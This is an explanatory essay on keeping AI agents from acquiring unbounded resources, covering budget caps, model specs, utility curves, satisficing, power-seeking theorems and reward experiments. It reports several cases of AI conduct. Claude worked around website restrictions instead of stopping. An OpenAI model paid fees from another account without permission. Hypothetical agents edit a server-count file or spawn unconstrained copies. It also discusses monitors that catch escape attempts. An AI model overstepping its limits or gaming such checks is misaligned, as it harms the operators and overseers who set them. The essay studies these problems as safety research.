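A cap on rentals differs from this model because successful actions don't refill it, but the problem of unpaid losses remains. An agent with $30 left and an unfinished job could sign a contract that costs $30 today and $5,000 next month, after the agent's run has ended. The company can prevent this by charging the full $5,030 to the budget when the agent signs.

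### Limits on current agents

Developers commonly cap the number of steps or tool calls in a run and the money an account can spend. Some purchases also need a person's approval. The Tom's Guide article *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* describes OpenAI's dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, but a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details saved on shops' own websites. Tom's Guide therefore recommends one spending rule for every payment method. It also advises telling the dot that a budget limits spending but doesn't authorize a purchase, because someone who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker may not want the dot to buy one.

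Companies also try to train restraint into the models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a user wants to book a business trip to London. The model should first propose clear limits, here $4,000 and 24 hours, and must then stay within them even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another example, a user lets the model pay a supplier's regular invoices without asking if they are under $5,000, a limit that applies only to each individual payment, and the model must stop if the bank details change.

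The revision also lets users explicitly set aside the rule on controlling and reporting side effects. This used to be a root-level rule, which users and developers could not override. It is now a user-level principle, a change Zvi Mowshowitz regrets in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI added a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which covers an agent that asks a helper to rent the 26th server. Unless instructed otherwise, models must also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test.

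The October 2025 version also told models not to accumulate computing power, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. That wording doesn't cover an agent that rents 40 servers to be more likely to finish its job, because the servers are only a means to that end. The rules on agreed bounds and side effects are more useful in that case.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to report that it can't do a task as specified rather than subvert a safeguard. The constitution and OpenAI's Spec describe the companies' aims. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

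In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The restriction blocked one way of doing the task, but Claude still had the task to finish. Most of the cases don't involve budgets, and a list of workarounds can't show how often Claude stopped when it met a restriction.

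Something similar can happen with money. Financiarul's *Un model OpenAI a plătit fără permisiune comisioane dintr-un portofel de test* describes an OpenAI model in training that had no funds for a task on a cryptocurrency test network, so it paid the fees from someone else's account.

A refusal that doesn't end the run gives such an agent time to try something else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could likewise end the run when its agent asks for a 26th server. The company would lose some legitimate work, and an agent that expected the cut-off would have the same reasons to gamble or play safe as the players of the coin game.

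## Choosing how the value of repetition falls

A hard stop leaves the agent with an incentive to get the 26th server. A designer can weaken or remove that incentive by making later servers worth less to the agent. The agent then stops at a point that depends on how the value falls and on what it gives up to get each further server.

### Four curves

Let V(n) be the value to the agent of having n servers, and suppose each server costs c in the same units. The agent rents another server as long as doing so raises V by more than c. If V is smooth and has diminishing returns, the agent stops near the point where the slope of V equals c.

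The logarithmic curve V(n) = 25 ln(1 + n) has a slope of 25/(1 + n), so the agent stops renting servers near n = 25/c − 1, where c is the cost per server. If c falls to a hundredth, the agent rents about a hundred times as many servers.

The curve V(n) = 100(1 − e^(−0.1n)) also rises forever, but it never reaches 100. In the general form 1 − e^(−an), a larger a makes the curve level off sooner. The slope of V is 10e^(−0.1n), so if each server has a cost of c, the agent stops near n = 10 ln(10/c). It stops at about 23 servers when c is 1 and about 69 when c is 0.01. Each tenfold cut in c adds about 23 servers, and at zero cost the agent never stops.

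A flat cap, such as V(n) = 5 × min(n, 20), gives the agent 5 units for each server up to the twentieth and nothing for any after that. A set point, such as V(n) = −(n − 20)², gives the highest value at exactly 20 servers and a lower value for each server fewer or more.

| Value of n servers | Servers at cost 1 | Servers at cost 0.01 | Servers at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ln(1 + n) | 24 | 2,499 | never stops |
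| 100(1 − e^(−0.1n)) | 23 | 69 | never stops |
| 5 × min(n, 20) | 20 | 20 | 20 or any larger number |
| −(n − 20)² | 19 or 20 | 20 | 20 |

A designer who tested these curves only at a cost of 1 would see little difference between them. Their results diverge when servers get cheap, or when the agent finds some it doesn't have to pay for.

Whether a curve has a ceiling also affects how much harm the agent will accept. On the exponential curve, an agent with 20 servers can gain at most another 13.5 units, so no number of extra servers makes up for a harm it scores at −14. On the logarithmic curve, about 10 billion servers would make up for a harm of −500. Economists call the exponential curve constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) when they apply it to wealth.

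The flat cap removes the agent's reason to rent a 21st server but doesn't give it a reason not to, so any other small advantage is enough to make it rent one. A set point does give it a reason not to, but can also make the agent try to reduce the count. With a set point of 20, an agent that counts 30 servers has a reason to remove ten, which is a problem if those ten belong to another team.

### Why a capped goal can still drive endless action

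The agent can read the number of servers it has rented from a bill, but the company needs working servers. Suppose each server now works with probability 0.9 instead of 0.95, and the agent again gets 100 units if at least 20 work and nothing otherwise. The job succeeds 12% of the time with 20 servers, 97% with 25 and 99.99% with 30. As before, every extra server helps at least a little.

The agent stops at 26 servers when each costs 1 and at 30 when each costs 0.01, far below the 69 it reaches with the exponential curve. When servers are free, it never stops. If a single outage could take down every server at one provider, the agent would also have a reason to rent from a second provider and then a third.

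The 32-paperclip goal has the same flaw. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) extends the objection to a factory AI told to make exactly one million clips, since the AI can always recount them. He allows for exceptions, such as a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalises strategies with excessively wide-ranging effects.

This argument works only if doubt lingers, further activity can reduce the doubt or repair a shortfall, and the agent doesn't lose more by the activity than it gains. A designer can try to prevent either of the last two conditions from holding.

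### Answering Bostrom with a cost

Suppose a 1% chance of having miscounted takes one unit off the agent's expected utility, and each recount halves that chance. The first recount gains half a unit, the second a quarter, and so on. If making a recount also loses the agent 0.01 units, it stops after six recounts, and if the loss is a millionth of a unit, it stops after 19. Even a tiny loss per recount therefore ends the checking, as long as it counts in the agent's utility.

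Designers can also penalize planning. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) proposes subtracting a penalty κ(T) from the agent's utility, where T is the effort it spends on planning, such as the number of search steps. The agent stops planning when the gain from more planning no longer exceeds the added penalty. The guarantee that this is the best place to stop depends on κ being convex, so that each further unit of planning adds at least as much penalty as the one before.

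An agent can avoid a penalty on its own effort by delegating. A commenter on Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without this aversion, and the copy would work tirelessly on the fortress.

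Pihlakas replies that the copy still has drawbacks for the main agent, which remains accountable for what the copy does and whose other objectives may suffer. That answers the objection only if the agent's own utility function includes those drawbacks. A penalty on the agent's own effort leaves them out, but a penalty on every server in use, whoever rented it, would include them and would also cover servers that the agent had broken into.

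### Answering Bostrom with a deadline or a set point

With a deadline, the agent values only the number of servers working at, say, noon on Friday. After noon, no recount or rental can change the result, so the agent has no reason to continue. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests short time horizons because they make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task. But a deadline doesn't limit renting before noon, and it may lead the agent to rent everything at once. It also gives the agent no reason to return the servers afterwards. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't even end the checking, because a recount never becomes pointless.

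A set point limits the renting even when servers are free. Suppose the agent's utility is −(X − 20)², where X is the number of servers that work. If it rents n servers, each with a 0.9 chance of working, its expected utility is

−[0.09n + (0.9n − 20)²]

The first term is the variance of X, a measure of how unpredictable the number is, and the second is the squared distance of its average from 20. The best choice under this objective is to rent 22 servers, but the job then succeeds only 62% of the time, because the objective penalizes 21 working servers as much as 19. The designer therefore has to include spares in the target. If the set point is 23 working servers, the agent rents 25 or 26, and the job succeeds at least 97% of the time.

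The agent can still gain by making X more predictable, for instance by inspecting its servers over and over. It may even go back to hoarding. If it can switch servers off, it could rent 40 and run exactly as many as the set point requires, since idle servers wouldn't count. A set point on all rented servers, idle or not, prevents this hoarding but not the repeated inspections. For the server job, the company could put a set point of 25 on rentals, apply a small penalty to every inspection and give no value to anything that happens after the deadline.

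### Utility that falls after enough

Vamplew and colleagues make the case for a falling curve in reinforcement learning, the method of training agents with rewards. As Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a curve that merely flattens can work for an agent with several objectives, because it turns to another objective when one levels off. An agent with a single objective has nothing else to turn to, so it keeps climbing however shallow the slope. They propose the utility

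u = −|ω − G|

where G is the total reward the agent collects and ω is the amount that counts as enough. They give the example of agents gathering a shared resource, where one that takes more than it needs leaves less for the others. One advantage of this approach is that a single training run can produce policies for many values of ω, so the user can compare them before choosing one. Vamplew and colleagues report no experiments.

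In this formula, the penalty for excess grows by one unit per unit of reward, which may be too slow if the agent has another motive. In the earlier example of selling computing time, each server brought in 1.1 units. With a set point of 20 servers and a penalty of 1 for each extra one, the agent gains 0.1 from every server past the twentieth and never stops adding them. A squared penalty adds 1 for the 21st server and 3 for the 22nd, so the agent stops at 21.

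Discounting creates a bigger gap. Vamplew and colleagues define G as a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward received at step i by γ^i, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each rental counts as one unit of reward. An agent that rents a server at every step from step 1,000 onwards, forever, adds only 0.004 to G. Its penalty hardly changes, even though its rentals eventually exceed any finite limit. A designer who wants to limit the total should use an undiscounted count.

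A set point applied to the average over runs has the same weakness as an average budget. An agent that rents no servers in half its runs and 40 in the other half gets a perfect score, but it would score −20 in every run if the set point applied to each run separately. Vamplew and colleagues note that the two versions may need different training algorithms.

Curved utilities make training harder in other ways. Standard algorithms rely on adding up rewards step by step. A curved utility breaks that, so the agent may need to see its past rewards, just as it needed to see its count under a fixed budget. Developers also often add small extra rewards to guide an agent toward its goal, which they can do without changing the best policy when rewards are ordinary. Under a curved utility, these extra rewards can change what the agent should do. For example, if the set point is 20, an agent that has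 picked up 5 units of guidance reward has a reason to stop at 15 units of real reward.

Pihlakas proposes extending set points to several objectives by adding up the squared distance from each target, weighted by that target's importance. Eating twice as much as usual does not make up for having nothing to drink, but a simple sum of food and water would treat the two as interchangeable. With squared distances, missing one target by four units gives a penalty of 16, while missing four targets by one unit each gives a penalty of only 4, so the agent attends to whichever target it is furthest from. For things people can always use more of, like money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead.

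With squared targets, a target that is out of reach can absorb all the agent's effort, because it always stays the furthest from being met. Pihlakas accepts that the agent must sometimes give up such a target. Pihlakas has used squared targets in workforce-planning software for 15 years, which is good evidence that they can balance competing needs in a scheduling program. An agent that acts on its own is a harder case. In later experiments by Pihlakas and colleagues, language models often drifted from such targets into maximising.

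### Satisficers

Bostrom's objection applies to an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. In the 1940s and 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described what he called satisficing, in which a decision-maker stops searching once it finds a good enough option. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) defines satisficing as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum, and argues that it is more than a way to approximate optimising with less effort. For example, an organism's attitude to risk can switch depending on whether it has reached its level. The level has to be attainable, because in the paper's model an agent whose level is too high never settles on an option.

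A threshold rules out bad options but doesn't choose among the good ones. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success, in the case where each server works with probability 0.9. Every plan with 24 or more servers passes. If the agent considers plans from smallest to largest, it rents 24. If it can rent up to 10,000 servers and picks at random among the plans that pass, it rents about 5,000 on average and has less than a 1% chance of renting 100 or fewer. An ordinary maximiser that pays 1 unit per server would rent 26. The danger of a satisficer therefore depends heavily on how it searches and breaks ties, which the usual definition doesn't specify.

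A satisficer may not stay one either. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But if it is able to rewrite itself, it has another way to reach its target. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

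E(U if the agent maximises) ≥ E(U if the agent satisfices)

except where others punish agents for being maximisers. When the task is complicated and rewriting is easy, the simplest acceptable plan may be to become a maximiser and leave the work to it.

The inequality shows that the satisficer would accept the rewrite, but not that it would prefer it. An agent whose ordinary plan already reaches the threshold doesn't need to rewrite itself. A commenter on the post gave an example where only the rewrite reaches the threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out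 for ten and expect nine, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

Sally doesn't need to become a maximiser in everything, since a binding promise to refuse the first offer would work just as well. Another commenter similarly argued that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance, instead of one move at a time, has no need to rewrite itself. But in this game it would still act as a maximiser would. Armstrong's argument is strongest where an agent can't work out a good strategy beforehand and can easily create a maximiser instead. A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it, and that maximiser might keep gathering them after the satisficer was content.

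Part of the disagreement arises because "content with nine" has two meanings, which the commenters also distinguished. An agent can cap the expected number of clips, min(E[clips], 9), or take the expectation of the capped number, E[min(clips, 9)]. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 clips and otherwise produces none. The expected number of clips is ten, so an agent that caps the expectation is satisfied with the gamble. An agent that caps the number values the gamble at 0.09 and would much rather have nine clips for certain. The second agent is more sensible, but it is still a maximiser with a flat cap, and Bostrom's objection fully applies to it.

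Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again would not necessarily be safer. An agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its expectation would never change.

### The retargetability theorem

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a more general reason to doubt that satisficing is enough in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found that agents can tend to keep their options open without being optimisers. This tendency depends on retargetability, which is whether a change in an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

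Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up in A when its settings are θ. The settings might be its utility function. The orbit of θ contains every version of those settings that one can make by shuffling which outcome gets which utility. Suppose that each version favouring A has n shuffles that turn it into a version favouring B, and that all the resulting versions are different. Then in every orbit,

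(number of versions with f(B) > f(A)) ≥ n × (number of versions with f(A) > f(B))

The proof is a matter of counting, since every version that favours A brings with it n versions of its own that favour B.

Their small example comes from Pac-Man. The player can either be eaten by a ghost immediately (A) or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple (B). The agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, which gives six possible arrangements. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

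| Utility of the ghost outcome | Arrangements | Maximiser's chance of choosing fruit | Satisficer's chance of choosing fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The maximiser favours fruit in four arrangements and the ghost in two, the two-to-one ratio that the theorem requires. The satisficer favours fruit in two, never favours the ghost, and is evenly split in the other four. A caption in the paper says that every kind of agent in the example strictly favours fruit in two thirds of arrangements, but the satisficer does so in only one third. The theorem still holds. Averaged over all six arrangements, both agents choose fruit two thirds of the time, so satisficing doesn't weaken the overall tendency in this example.

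The theorem covers satisficers because their choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the apple and the ghost swap utilities, a satisficer treats the apple as it treated the ghost before. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the theorem holds for any decision rule with this property, provided that B contains n copies of A and that the swaps leave the overall set of options unchanged. It therefore also covers agents that minimise utility, and quantilizers that draw from all options with equal probability.

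Suppose the agent in the server job can reach one final outcome with 20 servers, and 500 other equally simple outcomes only by renting more. Then at least 500 times as many arrangements favour renting more as favour stopping at 20, whether the agent maximises or satisfices.

### What the theorem leaves open about a particular agent

A designer who gives an agent a set point of 25 servers has deliberately chosen one arrangement. The theorem counts the other arrangements in the same orbit, including one in which 10,000 servers is the best number and 25 is one of the worst, but it doesn't imply that this agent has any of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes these results as tendencies across possible goals, not as facts about any fixed agent.

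Thorstad raises this objection against an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which the 2022 result builds on. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down. Most shuffles of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffles would matter if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and Thorstad finds that hard to assess. Ordinary mistakes also don't look much like random shuffles. A designer is far more likely to set the target at 30 instead of 25 than to swap the values assigned to 25 and 10,000.

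Thorstad also shows that the earlier theorem's conclusion depends heavily on how outcomes are counted. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents harmless just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do in the shutdown case either.

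That is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the theorem alone. The theorem is more useful as a warning to designers, because it shows that replacing a maximiser with a satisficer doesn't make up for a badly chosen utility function.

Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that developers will build AI that seeks power over the world. The results are no cause for concern if the agent's aims match people's interests, and they don't apply if nothing in its settings can redirect it. The training method also has to be able to find the relevant outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards for keys and swords can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword. If keys earn more reward than swords, it may stay in the first room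 with the key, but swapping the two rewards sends it out. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect.

Their argument about trained agents also assumes that different rewards produce different goals. They call this speculation, and acknowledge that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward at all. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists, among the advances still to be made, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training. Without such a theory, a company that trains an agent with a set point of 25 can't tell from the formula whether the agent has learned to stop at 25, to stop when the reward stops rising, or to rent as many servers as it usually needed in training. All three could look identical until a job needed a different number of servers.

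## Testing satiable objectives in trained agents

A designer can write satiation into a reward, but has to run the agent to find out whether the agent learned to stop. Researchers have tested this on small agents trained from scratch and on language models whose instructions state their targets.

### Why homeostatic reward has a cap

A homeostatic reward pays an agent for moving an internal need or quantity closer to its set point. Let h_t be the agent's needs at step t, and let D(h_t) measure how far they are from being met. D is zero when every need is met and can't be negative. The reward for a step is the fall in need:

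r_t = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1})

In the server job, D could be the squared distance from 20 servers. With no servers, D is 400. The first rental lowers it to 361, which gives a reward of 39. The twentieth rental gives a reward of 1, and the twenty-first gives a reward of -1. The reward for reaching the set point of 20 is therefore spread over the rentals that lead to it.

Over a run of T steps, every need except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

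[D(h_0) − D(h_1)] + [D(h_1) − D(h_2)] + … + [D(h_{T−1}) − D(h_T)] = D(h_0) − D(h_T) ≤ D(h_0)

The agent's total reward can never exceed the need it started with. If it returns a server to rent it again, it loses as much reward from the return as it gains from the new rental. The cap also holds when a need grows back by itself, as hunger does, because the agent loses reward as the need grows. If the agent gained reward for every meal but lost none as it got hungry, its total reward would have no cap.

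The cap still holds when rewards are discounted. Each need D(h_t) in the middle of the run then contributes −γ^(t−1)D(h_t) at the end of one step and +γ^t D(h_t) at the start of the next. Since γ is at most 1, these two terms add up to zero or less.

### Three needs and a reset button

A satiable reward looks hard to exploit, because cheating can earn only a fixed amount. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* by giving agents an easy way to cheat at two puzzles on a small grid. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for finishing sooner, and failure earns nothing.

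Metoyer added three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows a little every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door sets the matching need to zero. D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent can earn at most that much from the needs in an episode (one attempt at the puzzle).

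Some agents also had a reset button, an action that set all three needs to zero but did not help solve the puzzle. Pressing it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 a step, pressing it again seven steps later gives a reward of about 0.006, which only makes up for what the agent lost while the needs grew.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal in each small batch of experience to a standard size.

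| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the button solved 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it.

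The agents with the button didn't press it constantly. At the slower growth rate they typically pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing randomly among their seven actions. Most of them never learned the puzzle, and their behaviour stayed close to random. In DoorKey they usually got the key (73–92% of episodes) but seldom opened the door (14–17%), and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. Their needs stayed near zero throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from the needs.

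### The best policy would have solved the puzzle

The agents could not earn more reward by neglecting the puzzle. A failed episode can earn at most 0.75, whatever the agent does with the button, while an agent that presses once and then walks to the goal also earns the puzzle's reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle after the experiments. On every DoorKey layout, at the growth rates where agents had the button, a policy that pressed once or twice and then finished the puzzle earned at least 1.46 after discounting, compared with about 0.7 for the trained agents.

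The proof of the cap applies to the best policy, which PPO didn't find. Metoyer suggests an untested explanation, that the button's frequent small rewards may keep the agent from learning from the rare times it reaches the goal. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75, but it reaches the goal only rarely, by luck. The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but hardly any learned to do it again.

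These agents failed by doing too little useful work, and pressing their button did no harm. The result is weak evidence that a satiable agent will overrun its target, but good evidence that a cap on reward doesn't guarantee that the job gets done. In the server job, an equivalent agent would be able to edit the file that records how many servers are running. It could enter 20 and never start the job, or rent 200 and enter 20.

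The experiments test one learning algorithm on two small puzzles, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that rewards random behaviour, which matters because the failed agents ended up acting almost randomly. Another algorithm might have found the goal.

### Charging for the button

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, using DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

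| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. This threshold is low because a competent agent would soon meet the same needs anyway by picking up the key and opening the door. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so exactly where the trained agents change their behavior is unknown.

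How the total penalty compares with the 0.75 reward available from the needs may explain much of the difference. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents typically pressed 27 times an episode and lost 0.27. At 0.1, the same 27 presses would lose them 2.70. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make careless pressing a net loss, as well as to discourage an agent that already plays well. Even at 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than agents without a button.

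This remedy worked because Metoyer knew which action faked the relief. A company can penalize its agent for editing the server count if it detects the edit, but not for using a method the company hasn't thought of.

Metoyer also trained agents on the puzzle's reward alone. With normalisation on, they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the slow-growing needs raised that to 20, and adding the free button as well cut it to 1. So in this setting the satiable reward helped only when the agent couldn't fake it. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent for the key and the door, since agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as those whose needs did.

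### Repetition that loses reward

Some DoorKey agents without a button kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved a need, even though doing this was bad for them. With normalisation on, none of 20 agents did this at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At 1/20, the agents that did it lost 1.3 to 1.5 units an episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum while the agents handled the key.

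Metoyer trained 20 agents with normalisation off on an uncapped reward, which gave a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats. All 20 exploited it, averaging about 297 pick-ups an episode. None of the 100 agents trained on the satiable reward with normalisation off fell into this kind of repetitive cycle. This is the clearest evidence in the study that satiation can reduce repetition, although some repetition returned when normalisation was on. In KeyCorridor, agents with the satiable reward repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

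### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the later rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. The failed prediction that matters most to designers was that, with a penalty of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the puzzle. In fact, 7 kept pressing at least once an episode, and all 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected that at the fastest growth rate, 12 of 20 KeyCorridor agents would keep picking up the key, but none did.

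Several failed predictions concerned the causes of repetition. Metoyer's formula, which combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the bonus, predicted that a lower discount factor would leave at most 2 of 10 agents repeating pick-ups, but 7 did, the same number as before. Metoyer also thought that agents began repeating pick-ups before they first found the goal, so starting them in the goal room should have helped. However, 10 of 20 still repeated pick-ups, compared with 9 of 20 when they started elsewhere. Metoyer expected larger bonuses to increase repetition when normalisation was off, but no agents repeated pick-ups at any bonus size.

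The other predictions were that regrowing needs would speed up learning, that normalisation would make more agents press the button repeatedly, and that at least a fifth of the failed agents would have partly learned the puzzle before losing it. Only 7 of the 77 failed agents had done so. The last failure was due to a measurement fault. Metoyer counted any agent with more than five repeats an episode as exploiting the reward, but all ten agents in a control group that earned nothing from repeats also met this threshold. Recordings showed that these agents were only prolonging their episodes.

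### Language models with a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether language models stick to targets over a long run. The researchers used models that had already been trained and gave them targets through instructions and feedback, rather than training them on a satiable reward. Most companies would give an agent a target the same way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did four simple tasks ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model read the current quantities and replied with a number for each resource it wanted. It then saw its rewards, and its earlier actions stayed in the conversation.

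| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models often drove one far above its target |
| Two harvests | Divide 10 units a step between two resources, each worth less the more the model has | Both models often put everything into one |
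| Renewable food | Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more are left | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

The worst printed example is a GPT-4o mini run with two quantities, each with a target of 100. The model managed both for the first few steps, then began occasionally overconsuming the second. It took 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was taking 325 at a time, and the quantity ended 10,978 above its target. In another run, the model stayed close to both targets for about 40 steps before the second quantity started to climb, and that quantity ended 227 above its target.

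The models went wrong sooner in the harvest task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a mixture of both resources, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first at every step. It finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other, whereas an even split would have given it 615 of each. Telling the models that balancing the two is beneficial improved results considerably, but in one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini put everything into one resource from step 6 to the end.

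Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, because they aimed to describe the kinds of failure. They published files containing only the runs that went wrong. Judging by the numbering, these include at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two targets and at least six of Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten harvest runs without the hint. These counts include mild problems, such as needlessly using only a few different amounts, so the runaway rate may be much lower.

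*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, adds that models usually didn't recover after a run went wrong. BioBlue grew out of eight grid worlds that Pihlakas had built to test set points, diminishing returns, sustainable harvesting and the sharing of resources between agents. BioBlue removes the map, so a model can't fail by getting lost.

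### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's leading hypothesis is that the models imitated their own earlier actions. A language model continues the text in its context, and after 30 steps that text contains a long list of its own actions. A model can easily continue 15, 20, 25 with 30, whatever the quantity's current level. The hypothesis also fits the 90 identical harvests and a renewable-food run in which GPT-4o mini kept repeating 2, 3, 4 while the stock was at its maximum.

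Other research supports the general idea. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, is a significant problem for language-model agents on three realistic benchmarks. Imitation may also carry over from one task to the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes agents that store records of past work and draw lessons from them. Such an agent can repeat an old error by turning it into a rule. The paper proposes writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards, which raised success rates on new tasks.

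But imitation doesn't explain how a run first goes wrong, and it should also affect a model with one target. The revised abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives.

The instructions might instead have stopped influencing the models' actions. Lack of space wouldn't explain this, because the models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once, still had plenty of room. In the 10,978 run, GPT-4o mini also kept the first quantity within ten units of its target at every step that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, which would be unlikely if the instructions had no effect. The experiments still don't rule out that the instructions had less influence as the history grew.

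The set-up may have encouraged the models to over-consume. The feedback listed an uncapped reward for consuming alongside the penalties for missing a target, and the instructions were to optimise for the best rewards. A model that attended only to the consumption reward would have had a reason to keep consuming. This can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions for the one-target task describe the same two kinds of reward and the models mostly handled that task.

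Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may favour maximising if developers add up a model's scores for different objectives, which treats the objectives as interchangeable. They propose training models on curved utilities instead, and other researchers have trained models to be averse to financial risk. They also suggest that long, monotonous runs shift a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or stress might affect a person, but BioBlue tests neither this idea nor the one about training.

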